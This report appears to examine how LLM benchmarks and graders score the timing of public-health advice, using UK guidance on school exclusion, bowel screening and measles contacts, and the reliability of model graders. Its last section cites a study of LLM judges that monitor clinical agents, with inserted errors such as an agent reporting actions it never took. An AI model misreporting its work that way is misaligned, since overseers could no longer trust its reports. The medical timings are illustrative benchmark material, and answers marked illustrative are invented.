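PubHealthBench's grader failed this answer, and Llama-3.3-70B labelled it a contradiction. The results include only the fail and the label, so they omit that the advice was up to a year late and contained two wrong intervals. The entry would probably have been the same if o1 had told clinics to vaccinate years before the recommended age. The grader may well have mentioned the delay in its written reasoning, but the results don't include that reasoning.

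Feldman and colleagues did not grade this answer, but under their definitions it would almost certainly pass on clarity, since it is brief and easy to follow, and fail on the other three criteria. Its intervals are not in the passage and misstate the rule, and it never mentions the recommended age. Here the four criteria capture that omission, which the single label "contradicts" does not, but they still don't show the direction of the error.

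For HealthBench, somebody would first have to write the criteria. A doctor with the guidance at hand might produce a list like this one, which is invented for illustration:

| Criterion | Points | Met by o1's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that MenACWY can follow MenC at any interval | +8 | No |
| Says to offer it at the recommended age | +5 | No |
| Explains that it protects against more groups of bacteria | +2 | No |
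| Tells people to wait a minimum time after MenC | −7 | Yes |

The positive points add up to 15, so the answer scores −7/15, or −0.47. Here the list records the direction of the error because its author included a criterion about waiting. Without that criterion, o1's answer would score 0, the same as a blank answer. An answer that told somebody years below the recommended age "there is no minimum gap, so vaccinate now" would score 8/15, or 0.53, because the list has no penalty for vaccinating too early.

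Published accounts differ on what happens to a negative score. In *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, the program raises any negative score to 0, so harmful advice like o1's again scores the same as a blank answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official protocol, lets the score for one conversation stay negative and then averages over conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a similar method for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, where only the final average is limited to the reporting range. If a model gave o1's answer to one question and a perfect answer to another, its average would be 0.50 if negative scores were raised to 0 before averaging and 0.27 if they were not.

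### Benchmarks that come close to scoring timing

No guideline benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to label the advice in free-text answers as too early or too late under official guidance. CPGBench, the benchmark of longer conversations in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, splits each of its 32,155 recommendations into a context, an action and a goal, with no separate field for time. Its grader gives an answer 1 if it covers the essential idea and 0 if it doesn't. In doubtful cases, a match of more than 50% is enough for a 1.

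One guideline in CPGBench's grading prompt recommends diabetes screening every three years from age 30 for adults with Down syndrome. An answer that recommended screening them "every five years from age 40" would get the disease, population and test right but the interval and starting age wrong. The grader might fail this answer for contradicting the guideline, or pass it for matching more than half of it.

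Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, had two specialists grade answers about abnormal cervical screening results. One of their error labels, "wrong surveillance interval", does not distinguish intervals that are too short from those that are too long. Another, "undermanagement", covers both omitting a procedure and delaying it. It accounted for 65 of the 165 serious errors, so readers can't tell how many of these were delays and how many were omissions. The specialists never used the interval label, but Eroğlu and Eroğlu warn against concluding that such errors cannot occur, because nobody independently checked the reliability of the specialists' labels.

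*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a mark from 1 to 5 for respecting the relevant time window. That mark doesn't distinguish advice that is too early from advice that is too late either.

The closest match comes from mental health. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations in which a user goes through a crisis and, in some versions, recovers. They sorted the user's condition into four states, from acute danger to rebuilding a routine, and the chatbot's advice into immediate help, connection to further support, and long-term care. A table gives the label for each combination. For example, long-term care advice is "premature" for someone in acute danger, and a breathing exercise is "lagging" for someone already rebuilding a routine.

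This works because the researchers set the expected answers in a table before grading began. However, the table is based on suggestions about readiness from three mental-health professionals and earlier research, and no agency has issued it as guidance. The states also have no dates, so the method would not detect a scabies surveillance period that was six weeks too short.

### Comparing field by field

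A grader that records direction could use the eight fields introduced earlier, from population to status. The procedure below combines published parts, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Fill in the fields for the guidance passage, once per question, and have an expert check them.
2. Split the answer into separate recommendations and fill in the same fields for each one, using a model that has not seen the guidance.
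3. Match each recommendation in the answer to one in the guidance by action and population.
4. Convert the times to the same starting event and the same unit with an ordinary program.
5. Compare the times, allowing a stated tolerance, and choose a label.
6. Store the words in the answer and in the passage that decided the label.

For the MenACWY answer, the result would look like this:

| Field | Guidance passage | o1's general rule | o1's exception |
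|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Had MenC at age 10 or over | Same | Same, and at immediate risk |
| Action | Offer MenACWY | Give MenACWY | Give MenACWY |
| Earliest start | The recommended age | Not stated | Not stated |
| Minimum interval after MenC | None | 12 months | 4 weeks |
| Deciding words | "at any interval after MenC vaccine" | "at least 12 months after that MenC dose" | "a minimum interval of 4 weeks" |
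| Label | | Start too late | Start too late |

The table excludes the latest start, end and status because they do not affect this comparison. The missing age would get its own label, "omitted". Anyone who disagrees with a label can check it against the two quotations.

The expert check in step 1 is practical because each question needs it only once, however many models are tested. It is also necessary because a language model can misrepresent the guidance. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) used a language model to turn English clinical guidelines into rules that a computer can run, and the model had trouble with rules that contained several steps or times. For a recommendation to offer a particular CT scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate action. The drainage sets the deadline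 for the scan, so a grader using that output could not tell whether advice to scan was late.

In step 2, the model should not see the guidance, because it might then read the correct time into a vague answer. It also has to attach each time to the right action. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, tested this on artificial clinical notes with instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks". GPT-4o-mini, the model that PubHealthBench uses as a grader, scored an F1 of 0.96 for finding the actions but only 0.53 for pairing each action with the right date. A system that used trained models to find and link the phrases, and a fixed program to calculate the dates, scored 0.99 or higher.

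The comparison somewhat favors that system, since its training notes came from the same generator as the test notes, while GPT-4o-mini had no training examples. Newer models would presumably do better than GPT-4o-mini. There is still a good reason to leave the dates to a program. Laufer and colleagues point out that if a date is wrong, either the system linked the wrong phrase or the program converted it wrongly, and a reviewer can check both.

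Conversion sometimes requires a fact that neither the answer nor the guidance passage contains, such as the day scabies treatment ended. The program can assume a typical outbreak, but it should store that assumption with the label.

The tolerance in step 5 has a precedent in research on colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel that some patients repeat every few years. *Adherence to 2020 US Multi-Society Task Force Guidelines for Post-Polypectomy Surveillance* classified real appointments as early or late if they fell more than six months before or after the recommended date. Each question needs its own tolerance, because six months is reasonable for a ten-year interval but very generous for a one-year interval, and it would make most infection-control rules meaningless.

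*FLUID* (2026) evaluates systems that guide people through practical tasks. It also matches the content of an instruction before it checks the timing. Each instruction has a window that opens when the user first needs it and closes when it stops being useful. An instruction given outside its window scores zero, the same as one the system never gave. A public-health grader should record these cases separately, because "too late" and "omission" are different findings.

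Step 6 can use a method from CPGBench, whose grader must return short excerpts from the answer along with the score. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the answer.

Storing each decision also exposes grading errors that totals can hide. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), human reviewers found 608 timing errors in summaries of psychiatric records, and a model grader found 602. The totals were close even though the grader missed 169 of the 175 errors of one kind and reported 200 others that the reviewers had not.

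### Hedged answers and answers with several parts

Models often give a range or an approximate time. For example, a model asked about the child with diarrhoea might answer "a day or two". Only the upper end of that range meets the English rule, so a parent could follow the answer and still send the child back too early, after 24 hours.

*SatIR* (2026), a system for matching patients to clinical trials, converts each vague time into two windows, one in which a fact certainly holds and a wider one in which it possibly holds. A grader could likewise reserve "too early" for answers that are early on every reading, and use "possibly too early" for answers that are early on only some readings, such as "a day or two".

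When an answer gives a range, the grader needs to compare each end with the guidance. In *Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals*, ChatGPT recommended "5–10 years" in 91 cases, whereas the guideline panel did so in four. The study classed even vaguer answers, such as "3–10 years", as "other". This avoids giving them credit, but it doesn't show whether the range started too early, ended too late, or both.

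The same study recorded "no answer" when a response left the decision to the specialist. For the sick child, "ask the school" would be an omission, since the guidance has a definite rule. "48 hours, but check with the school" would not be an omission, because it includes the rule and the referral does no harm. If the question leaves out a fact that changes the rule, such as the child's age in a STEC case, a request for that fact should have its own label rather than count as an omission.

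Answers with several recommendations need several labels. *Performance of DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o in answering esophageal cancer-related questions* gave each faulty answer one label, for its most prominent error. A grader using that method on o1's zanamivir answer would have to choose between labelling the stopped treatment and labelling the switch to another drug.

Adding everything into one score can be just as misleading. Under HealthBench's formula, an answer that meets all four of its 5-point criteria and one criterion worth −10 scores 0.5, even if the −10 is for telling a doctor to stop a drug that the patient needs. A count of each label would keep that error visible.

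Each of those counts should also be divided by the number of cases in which that error could occur. Min and colleagues calculated the rate of lagging advice only from turns in which the user was ready to move on, because advice can't lag behind somebody who is still in acute danger. Similarly, a rate for "end too early" should include only questions where the guidance sets an end. Otherwise, the error would look rare in a benchmark with few such questions.

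### True additions that the grader cannot find

The scabies answer correctly adds that itching can continue after treatment. PubHealthBench's grader would accept this addition if the supporting section were among the five extra passages. The grader in Feldman and colleagues' study would fail the addition on faithfulness, because that grader receives only the surveillance passage.

The five extra passages are only a partial solution. One reason is that the search for them uses the question, so nothing a model adds to its answer can affect which passages the grader receives. The field-by-field procedure could instead run a new search for each added statement, using that statement as the query.

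Feldman and colleagues' results suggest that such a search could work well. Their best setup placed the right passage among the first five results for 97% of the questions, and among the first ten for 99%. But those questions came from the passages and shared much of their wording, so a statement in a chatbot's own words would probably be harder to match to a passage. Their search also covered 5,358 passages, about a quarter of the number of sections the PubHealthBench team originally extracted, and some true statements will appear only in guidance that the search did not cover. An addition for which the search finds no match should therefore be labelled "not found" until a person has checked it.

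The grader has to compare the population as well as the action, or it will accept advice that follows a rule meant for a different child. For example, a model might tell the parent of a ten-year-old with ordinary diarrhoea to keep the child at home for 48 hours and then wait for clearance from a health professional. A search for similar words would find a clearance rule in the school guide, but that rule is for cases such as a child under 6 with STEC.

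## What do infection control, screening and outbreak response each require of the test?

A model can misstate any field of a recommendation, but the field that matters most differs between areas of public health. In infection control, it is usually when a restriction may end. Screening guidance depends first on who the person is, since the NHS offers a bowel cancer test to a healthy person of 60 but not to one of 40. In an outbreak, people who met the same infectious child can each have a different deadline.

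The table below splits one current rule from each area into the eight fields. The chickenpox rule comes from UKHSA's *A to Z of infectious diseases in children and young people's settings* (2026), the screening rule from the NHS's *Bowel cancer screening*, and the measles rule from UKHSA's *National measles guidelines* (2026), last revised on 28 July 2026.

| Field | Chickenpox at school | Bowel cancer screening in England | Baby living with a measles case |
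|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People with chickenpox | People aged 50 to 74 without symptoms | Babies aged 6 to 8 months |
| Starting event | The spots first appear | A birthday, then the previous test | The case's rash appears |
| Action | Stay away from school | Home test for blood in the stool | Injection of antibodies |
| Earliest start | At once | Age 50, 52 or 54, depending on when the person turned 50 | At once |
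| Latest start | At once | None given | Ideally 72 hours, at most 6 days |
| Minimum interval | None | 2 years | None for a first dose |
| End | The spots have scabbed, usually after 5 days | Invitations stop at 75, but people can still ask for a test | After one dose |
| Status | Recommended | Offered, and the person decides | Recommended |

All the sample answers in the rest of this section are invented for illustration.

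### Infection control: when may the child go back?

Suppose a parent asks when a child with chickenpox may return to school.

| Illustrative answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "When the spots have scabbed over, usually about five days after they first appear." | Correct |
| "When the fever has gone, usually after two or three days." | End too early |
| "When all the scabs have fallen off and the skin has healed." | End too late |

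Both wrong answers resemble real guidance on other infections. Pupils with flu may return once they are better and no longer have a temperature. People with mpox stay infectious until the scabs have fallen off and the skin underneath is intact. A grader that searches for supporting passages could find one for either answer, so it has to check that the passage is about the right disease before it compares the dates.

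The answer "five days" on its own is harder to grade. UKHSA's table for school staff, *Public health exclusion periods in children and young people's settings*, gives five days from the first appearance of the rash. The *A to Z*, which UKHSA updated on the same day, requires the child to wait for the spots to scab, which usually takes five days. The two pages differ for a child who still has fresh blisters on day 5. A grader with both pages could accept "five days" for an ordinary case and use "possibly too early" if the question mentions fresh blisters. For a child with a weakened immune system, the *A to Z* gives no number of days and requires every spot to have crusted over.

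The staff table covers 45 infections and conditions, and the restrictions end in several other ways. A pupil with scarlet fever may return 24 hours after starting antibiotics, but one with diphtheria has to wait until a health professional confirms it is safe. A pupil with hepatitis A stays away for seven days, counted from the *first* symptom. If that pupil's diarrhoea stops on day 2, the general rule for diarrhoea would allow a return on day 4, three days too early.

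A pupil with whooping cough can return to school after two days of antibiotics, or 14 days after the first symptoms if they take none. A program that applied this rule literally would keep a pupil who started antibiotics on day 13 away until day 15, a day longer than an untreated pupil. UKHSA presumably didn't intend that, and a grader should probably accept either date. The expert check of the fields is meant to catch cases like this.

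The table requires no exclusion for 16 of the 45 conditions, including conjunctivitis and head lice. An answer that keeps a child with conjunctivitis at home "until the eyes clear" should get the label "added". The grader doesn't need to search other guidance first, because UKHSA directly addresses exclusion for these conditions.

Different ways of counting days can also lead a grader to mark a correct answer wrong. Under the staff table, pupils with measles stay away until four days after the rash started. The national measles guidelines specify four full days and count the day the rash starts as day 0, so the pupil can return on day 5. *MMR catchup programme*, a government page for general practices, gives five days from the onset of the rash. If the day the rash starts is the first of those five, the pupil also returns on day 5. A grader that compared only "four" with "five" would find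 an error where there may be none. Four days is also a minimum, since the guidelines advise pupils to return only after they have fully recovered.

Some work restrictions start and end relative to different events. UKHSA excludes health workers who have been exposed to measles and lack proof of immunity. The exclusion runs from the fifth day after their first exposure until 21 days after their last. A nurse exposed on day 0 and again on day 3 would therefore be off work from day 5 to day 24. An answer that counted both periods from the last exposure would give the right return date but leave the nurse at work until day 8. If the nurse had the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) on day 4 and remained free of symptoms, they could return on day 18. A grader that stored only the 21-day period would mark an answer of day 18 as too early.

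There is little evidence on how well models handle exclusion periods. The closest figures are PubHealthBench's multiple-choice scores by topic, which Harris and colleagues report for 21 models. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored highest overall. It correctly answered 94.6% of questions on healthcare infections, antibiotic resistance and sepsis, and 90.3% of those on gut infections and food safety. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, scored 50.9% and 45.1% respectively.

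These scores combine exclusion periods with everything else in each topic, and Harris and colleagues did not score timing separately. The published scabies example is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### Screening: who should have the test at all?

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms. In the English bowel programme, people use a kit called FIT to collect a small stool sample at home, and a laboratory checks it for blood. Whether the programme's rules apply depends on the person's age and symptoms, so the questions put to the model need to vary both.

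| Person asking | Illustrative answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, well, had a clear test a year ago | "Your next kit should come in about a year. The NHS sends one every two years." | Correct |
| Aged 45, well | "Ask for a stool test now and repeat it every year." | Added |
| Aged 60, had a clear test a year ago, has noticed bleeding for a month | "Your last test was clear, so wait for the next kit." | Omitted (see a GP) |

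For the well person of 45, "added" describes the advice better than "start too early", although the programme does start at 50. Following the advice would mean five tests before the programme offers any, rather than one recommended test on the wrong date. The grader can still record that the person is five years below the starting age. The answer may come from American guidance, which starts at 45.

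The age range balances benefits and harms. The NHS starts at 50 because the risk of bowel cancer rises with age. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS bowel cancer screening*, 2 to 3 in every 100 people who do the test need further investigation. This is usually a colonoscopy, which in rare cases damages the bowel. Screening younger people would find fewer cancers, but those with a positive result would still face the follow-up. In *Bowel cancer*, the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers, recommends the test every two years between 50 and 74.

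None of these pages advises a healthy 45-year-old *against* a test. They simply don't include one, so "reversed" would be too strong.

The rules also differ at the two ends of the age range. A well 51-year-old may not have had a kit yet, since some people get their first at 52 or 54. At 76, people no longer receive kits automatically, but they can phone the helpline to ask for one every two years. It would be wrong to tell a 76-year-old either "You are too old for screening" or "your kit will arrive as usual". A benchmark that stored only "50 to 74" would omit the option to request a kit after 74.

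The grader needs a current passage as well. NHS England's *NHS rolls out lifesaving home testing for bowel cancer to over 50s* (2025) announced the final step of the expansion to age 50, but the leaflet cited above and the government's programme page, *Bowel cancer screening*, last updated in July 2024, still give 54 as the starting age. Northern Ireland has a separate timetable. People aged 59 there were to receive invitations only from 2 November 2026, according to 4NI's *Northern Ireland To Expand Bowel Cancer Screening To Ages 50–74 By 2031* (2026).

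A person with symptoms needs a different answer because they are no longer asking about screening, even if they use that word. NHS England's leaflet advises anyone who has had symptoms for three weeks or more, such as bleeding, weight loss or an unusual change in their stools, to speak to a GP, even after a recent screening test. The test can miss a cancer that was not bleeding when the person took the sample.

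An accurate statement about screening can be dangerous to someone with symptoms. If a 45-year-old with a month of bleeding asks about screening, "the NHS starts at 50" is true, and a grader given only the screening passage would probably pass it. But the answer doesn't tell them to see a GP, and anyone who relied on it might wait five years for screening.

The leaflet lists a close relative with bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease and inherited conditions such as Lynch syndrome as things that raise a person's risk, but it doesn't give a different schedule for people with these risks. If a model advises an earlier colonoscopy for someone with Lynch syndrome, the grader can't tell from the leaflet whether the advice is right. It should use "not found" until it has guidance for people at higher risk.

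A screening benchmark therefore needs groups of questions that differ by one fact, such as a healthy 45-year-old, a 45-year-old with bleeding and a 45-year-old whose mother had bowel cancer. The largest recent study has no such groups.

### What a study of 35 models found

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had on its website in May 2025. This panel grades preventive services, and most of its recommendations concern screening. The others cover counselling and preventive medication.

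For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question as if from someone in the relevant group. In one example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks whether he should be screened for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Johnson and Gaissmaier put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Three models were in both rounds.

GPT-4.1-mini graded each answer twice on whether it matched the official recommendation, and the main results include only answers that got the same grade both times. No person rated the answers. The two sets of grades agreed closely (kappa of 0.89 in 2025 and 0.94 in 2026), but a model can make the same mistake twice, so this agreement doesn't show that the grades were correct.

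On recommendations purely about screening, the models matched the Task Force in 62% of cases in 2025 and 71% in 2026. The scores of the three models tested in both rounds hardly changed, so the gain across all topics came from newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest overall in 2026, at 88%, and Llama 4 Scout scored lowest, at 50%.

The results by grade are more useful here, because the grades separate services that the Task Force recommends from those it advises against.

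| Task Force grade | Recommendations | Matched in 2025 | Matched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B: recommended, at least moderate benefit | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C: depends on the patient and doctor | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D: advised against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I: not enough evidence | 58 | 28% | 41% |

In this report's terms, advice to have a grade D service is "reversed". Advice to have a grade I service is closer to "added", because the Task Force reviewed the service and recommended neither for nor against it. Grade I made up 41% of the recommendations, so the low scores on it lower every model's total.

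An answer could fail on a grade D service without recommending it. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that most mismatches came from models avoiding a definite statement. In the main test in 2026, 85% of answers hedged or told the user to find more information. This hedging also helps explain the high scores on grade C services, for which the official advice is more or less to talk to a doctor.

In the main test, the question encouraged some of this caution by asking for "non-binding, hypothetical advice". Without that phrase, the share of answers that hedged fell to 51%, but the match rates changed much less. The two best models swapped places, with GPT-5.5 rising from 81% to 88% and Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 88% to 81%. Because their ranking depends on that phrase, it is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

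Models also seem to state recommendations more accurately than they apply them. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the Task Force's letter grade instead of advice, it gave the right grade in 94% of cases, whereas its ordinary advice had matched the Task Force's recommendation in 76%. Part of the problem is therefore how a model turns a recommendation it can state correctly into advice for a person, which a test of knowledge alone would miss.

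The study did not score timing separately. One published answer, from Claude Opus 4.8, correctly recommends syphilis screening in pregnancy and says to test at the first prenatal visit, then again later for people at higher risk. The grader gave a single verdict, which doesn't show whether it checked those times, so we can't tell whether an answer with the right test but the wrong interval would have passed.

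Johnson and Gaissmaier deliberately simulated only users who belonged to the group in the recommendation, because being outside a group doesn't automatically reverse the recommendation. Some grade D recommendations concern an age group, such as cervical screening before 21, so the study partly covers screening at the wrong age. It has no general measure of how often models suggest a test to somebody too young or too old.

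There is less evidence on British screening. None of PubHealthBench's ten topic areas is named for screening. The cervical study by Eroğlu and Eroğlu had a label for wrong intervals, but it concerned care after an abnormal result rather than invitations to healthy people. American results may also overstate how well the models would do on British screening if their training text contains more American guidance than British, though nobody seems to have measured this effect for screening.

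### Outbreak response: which deadline applies to which contact?

People who have been in contact with someone who has measles can sometimes have a vaccine or immunoglobulin to prevent the disease or make it milder. The vaccine prompts the body to make its own antibodies, while immunoglobulin supplies antibodies from donated blood plasma. Doctors give babies and pregnant women an immunoglobulin called HNIG, injected into a muscle. People with weakened immune systems get a larger dose into a vein, known as IVIG.

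Suppose a boy's measles rash appears on day 0. On day 4, his parent asks a chatbot whether it is too late to protect his seven-month-old sister.

| Illustrative answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "No, but act today. She should have an antibody injection within six days of his rash." | Correct |
| "Yes. Protection only works in the first 72 hours, so watch her for symptoms." | Omitted |
| "No. She can have an antibody injection in a week, when his test results are back." | Start too late, by 5 days |

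The 72 hours in the second answer is the ideal limit for both treatments, but HNIG remains an option until day 6. A false deadline like this prevents treatment rather than delaying it, so none of the timing labels fits. The grader should record the wrong deadline as the reason for the omission, to distinguish this answer from one that never considered treatment.

The correct answer for the sister would be wrong for some of the boy's other contacts. In this example, he last went to nursery two days before the rash, when he was already infectious. The table shows the situation on day 4 for four people.

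| Contact | Treatment | Count from | Ideally by | Latest | On day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister, 7 months | HNIG | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 6 | In time |
| Baby at the nursery, 7 months | MMR vaccine | Day −2 | Day 1 | No firm limit | Too late for this exposure |
| Pregnant nursery worker with no measles antibodies | HNIG | Day −2 | Day 1 | Day 4 | Last day |
| Child at the nursery who has a weakened immune system and needs IVIG | IVIG | Day −2 | Day 1 | Day 4, later if a specialist agrees | Last ordinary day |

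The two babies are the same age and were exposed in the same outbreak, but they need different treatments. UKHSA recommends HNIG for the sister because contact at home is more intense and the risk of severe disease is higher. The time also runs from the case's rash for people in the household, but from the last day of exposure for most others. "Within three days" therefore ends on day 3 for one baby and day 1 for the other.

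The eight fields also don't record what an action is for, which matters for the vaccine. After 72 hours, it is unlikely to do much against the exposure that has already happened, but it can still protect the nursery baby from the next case. In a school or nursery outbreak, UKHSA wants everyone who is susceptible to be offered it promptly, even without direct contact. A grader should therefore store the purpose with the action, because "vaccinate the baby today" is too late as treatment but sensible as future protection. Advising against the vaccine because "the 72 hours are over" would be a serious mistake.

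A dose given before the first birthday doesn't count towards the routine schedule. If a model correctly advised the nursery baby's parents about the outbreak but told them they could skip the next scheduled dose, its advice about that later dose would be wrong.

Many contacts with weakened immune systems need a rapid antibody test before a decision on IVIG. If the test can't be done within six days, the guidelines assume that a vaccinated patient born between 1970 and 1990 is immune and advise against IVIG, but they recommend it for an unvaccinated patient of the same age with no history of measles. This applies to most kinds of immune suppression, and stricter rules cover the most severe. An answer that says only "test first" is incomplete for both patients because it omits what to do when the test can't be done in time.

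Other outbreak deadlines apply to different people or are counted backwards from a future date. NHS England's *Measles guidance for healthcare services* requires clinicians to telephone the health protection team about a suspected case as soon as reasonably practical, and within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit gives a grader a firm cutoff, which "as soon as possible" does not. If a school with an outbreak is planning a trip, unvaccinated pupils should have the vaccine at least two weeks before departure, so the program has to work out the deadline from the departure date.

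The evidence behind the deadlines is less certain than the deadlines imply. UKHSA's review cites a 1990 measles epidemic in the United States in which vaccination within three days of the first case's rash had an estimated efficacy of only 4% among young children in the same household (95% confidence interval 0 to 36%). The grader should still apply the official limit, because its purpose is to measure agreement with guidance. It should also record how late the advice is, so that missing the 72-hour limit by an hour isn't treated as the same error as missing it by a week.

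Questions built from a single passage don't fit these rules well. The measles guidelines put the table of treatments for babies in one section and the rule about where to start counting in another, with a section on newborns between them. A grader given only the table could find "72 hours" but not whether to count from the rash or from the last exposure. Searching for the missing section may help, although Feldman and colleagues found that a passage's length and topic affected how well their search ranked it.

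There is also little published evidence on advice for outbreak contacts. On PubHealthBench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.5 scored 93.0% on vaccine-preventable diseases and immunisation, and 91.8% on a topic that combines tuberculosis, travel, animal-borne and emerging infections. Neither score measures whether a model can sort several contacts by age, household and day of exposure. A useful test would present one outbreak, with a question about each contact and a separate label for each answer. A model that gave every contact the same deadline would be right for some and wrong for others, and the pattern would show which rule it had applied.

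## How far can the grader be trusted?

UKHSA staff have checked their graders in two ways, with very different results. Harris and colleagues report that PubHealthBench's grader, GPT-4o-mini, was right on more than 99% of 10,517 test items. The following year, Feldman and colleagues compared a larger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, with two experts on 100 real answers. On factual consistency, the criterion closest to timing, the grader agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance.

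### Test items made from templates

The 10,517 items came from the multiple-choice questions, whose options the team already knew to be right or wrong. The team put one option at a time into a template that imitated a chatbot's reply, then checked whether the grader could tell right options from wrong ones. Nobody had to label the items by hand, so the test could be this large.

An item about the school rule on diarrhoea might read: "Thanks for your question. The child should stay at home until 48 hours after the last episode. I hope this helps." The grader is given the reference answer, which for a right item is the same text without the pleasantries, so a simple search for matching words would grade such an item correctly. Wrong items are harder because the question-writing model generated wrong options that were meant to be plausible, but each still makes a single, complete claim that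 differs from the reference answer.

Real answers seldom repeat the reference answer word for word. They may give the correct period but count it from a different event, add a stool test, or omit when the 48 hours begin. GPT-4o-mini's prompt has rules for additions and omissions, but an item that contains one complete option hardly tests either rule. A score of 99% shows only that the grader can follow its instructions and detect a clearly different answer. Harris and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o-mini's grades matched human grades on real free-text answers.

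### One hundred real answers

In the follow-up study, two experts and GPT-OSS-120B each marked the same 100 answers pass or fail on four criteria. The table gives the kappa for each pair of markers, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Criterion | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Grader and expert 1 | Grader and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.75) | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.78) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.83) |
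| Completeness | 0.76 (0.58 to 0.89) | 0.59 (0.40 to 0.73) | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.65) | 0.06 (−0.13 to 0.27) | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |
| Clarity | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.51) | 0.26 (0.07 to 0.44) | 0.61 (0.45 to 0.76) |

On faithfulness, the grader agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. It did somewhat worse on completeness, although the intervals overlap. On factual consistency, both of the grader's intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

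Kappa could be this low if, for example, an expert and a grader each failed 10 out of 100 answers, but mostly different ones.

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers. If each had picked 10 answers to fail at random, they would both pass 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

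$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

This grader agreed with the expert on 84% of the answers but found only two of the ten that the expert failed. A kappa of about 0.11 would also result if the expert and the grader each failed half of the answers and agreed on 56% of them. Feldman and colleagues publish the kappas without the underlying counts, so readers can't tell whether GPT-OSS-120B missed factual errors, found errors where there were none, or did both.

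When scoring advice on timing, a lenient grader could pass the answer "24 hours after the last episode" for faithfulness, because it stays on the subject of the passage, and for completeness, because it gives a period and a starting event. Only factual consistency directly tests whether the period is right.

The criterion also covers wrong doses, misdescribed groups of people and anything else that distorts the guidance, so 0.06 and 0.17 do not measure timing alone. The sample may have contained few factual errors, since the models in that study were given passages of guidance to use in their answers. If so, a few verdicts could change kappa substantially. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust this grader to judge dates, and Feldman and colleagues describe its scores on the criterion as indicative only.

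The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.46, which limits how closely any grader could agree with them. If two specialists disagree about whether an answer keeps the intended meaning of the guidance, a grader can't match both. Splitting the recommendation into fields should help, because people can decide whether "four weeks" matches "12 weeks" more easily than whether an answer is consistent overall.

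Real answers are not always this hard to grade. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark answers to quiz-style questions, and two of its authors marked 235 of the same answers. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 with one author and 0.73 with the other. GPT-4o had the correct answer and a particular incorrect answer to look for. A public-health grader could have the same help, such as a note that "24 hours" is the Australian rule.

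### When graders agree and are still wrong

Harris and colleagues also regraded the free-text answers with three other models: Llama-3.3-70B, MedGemma-27B and Phi-4-14B. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.64 across all four graders, which the team reasonably calls high agreement. This suggests that the verdicts aren't just peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, although all four graders could still make the same mistake.

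Graders can make the same mistake because they work from the same material. If an answer contains a true statement that the supplied passages omit, every grader that follows the prompt should fail it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes this problem in short-answer grading. Graders given only a reference answer gave low scores to correct answers that the reference did not include, and averaging several graders' scores cannot remove an error they share.

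Models also tend to overlook the same errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, on the work of AI agents in a simulated system of patient records. Ghafouri took runs in which the agent had done everything correctly and made 416 copies, each with one error. The table shows how often the graders caught some of these errors when they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the records.

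| Inserted error | Caught by an average grader | Caught by a majority of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 99% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% |
| Action reported as done but never taken | 80% | 90% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 49% | 35% |

A majority vote did at least as well as the average grader on most types of error. It did worse on misreported values because most of the graders missed the same cases. Across all errors, combining six graders was only slightly better than using the best one.

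Of these errors, a misreported value is also the most similar to a wrong period, because in both cases the answer gives a different number from the source. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the grader had noted the contradiction but passed the run anyway. A grader that had to name the error and its direction, rather than judge whether the whole answer is acceptable, would have less opportunity to do this.

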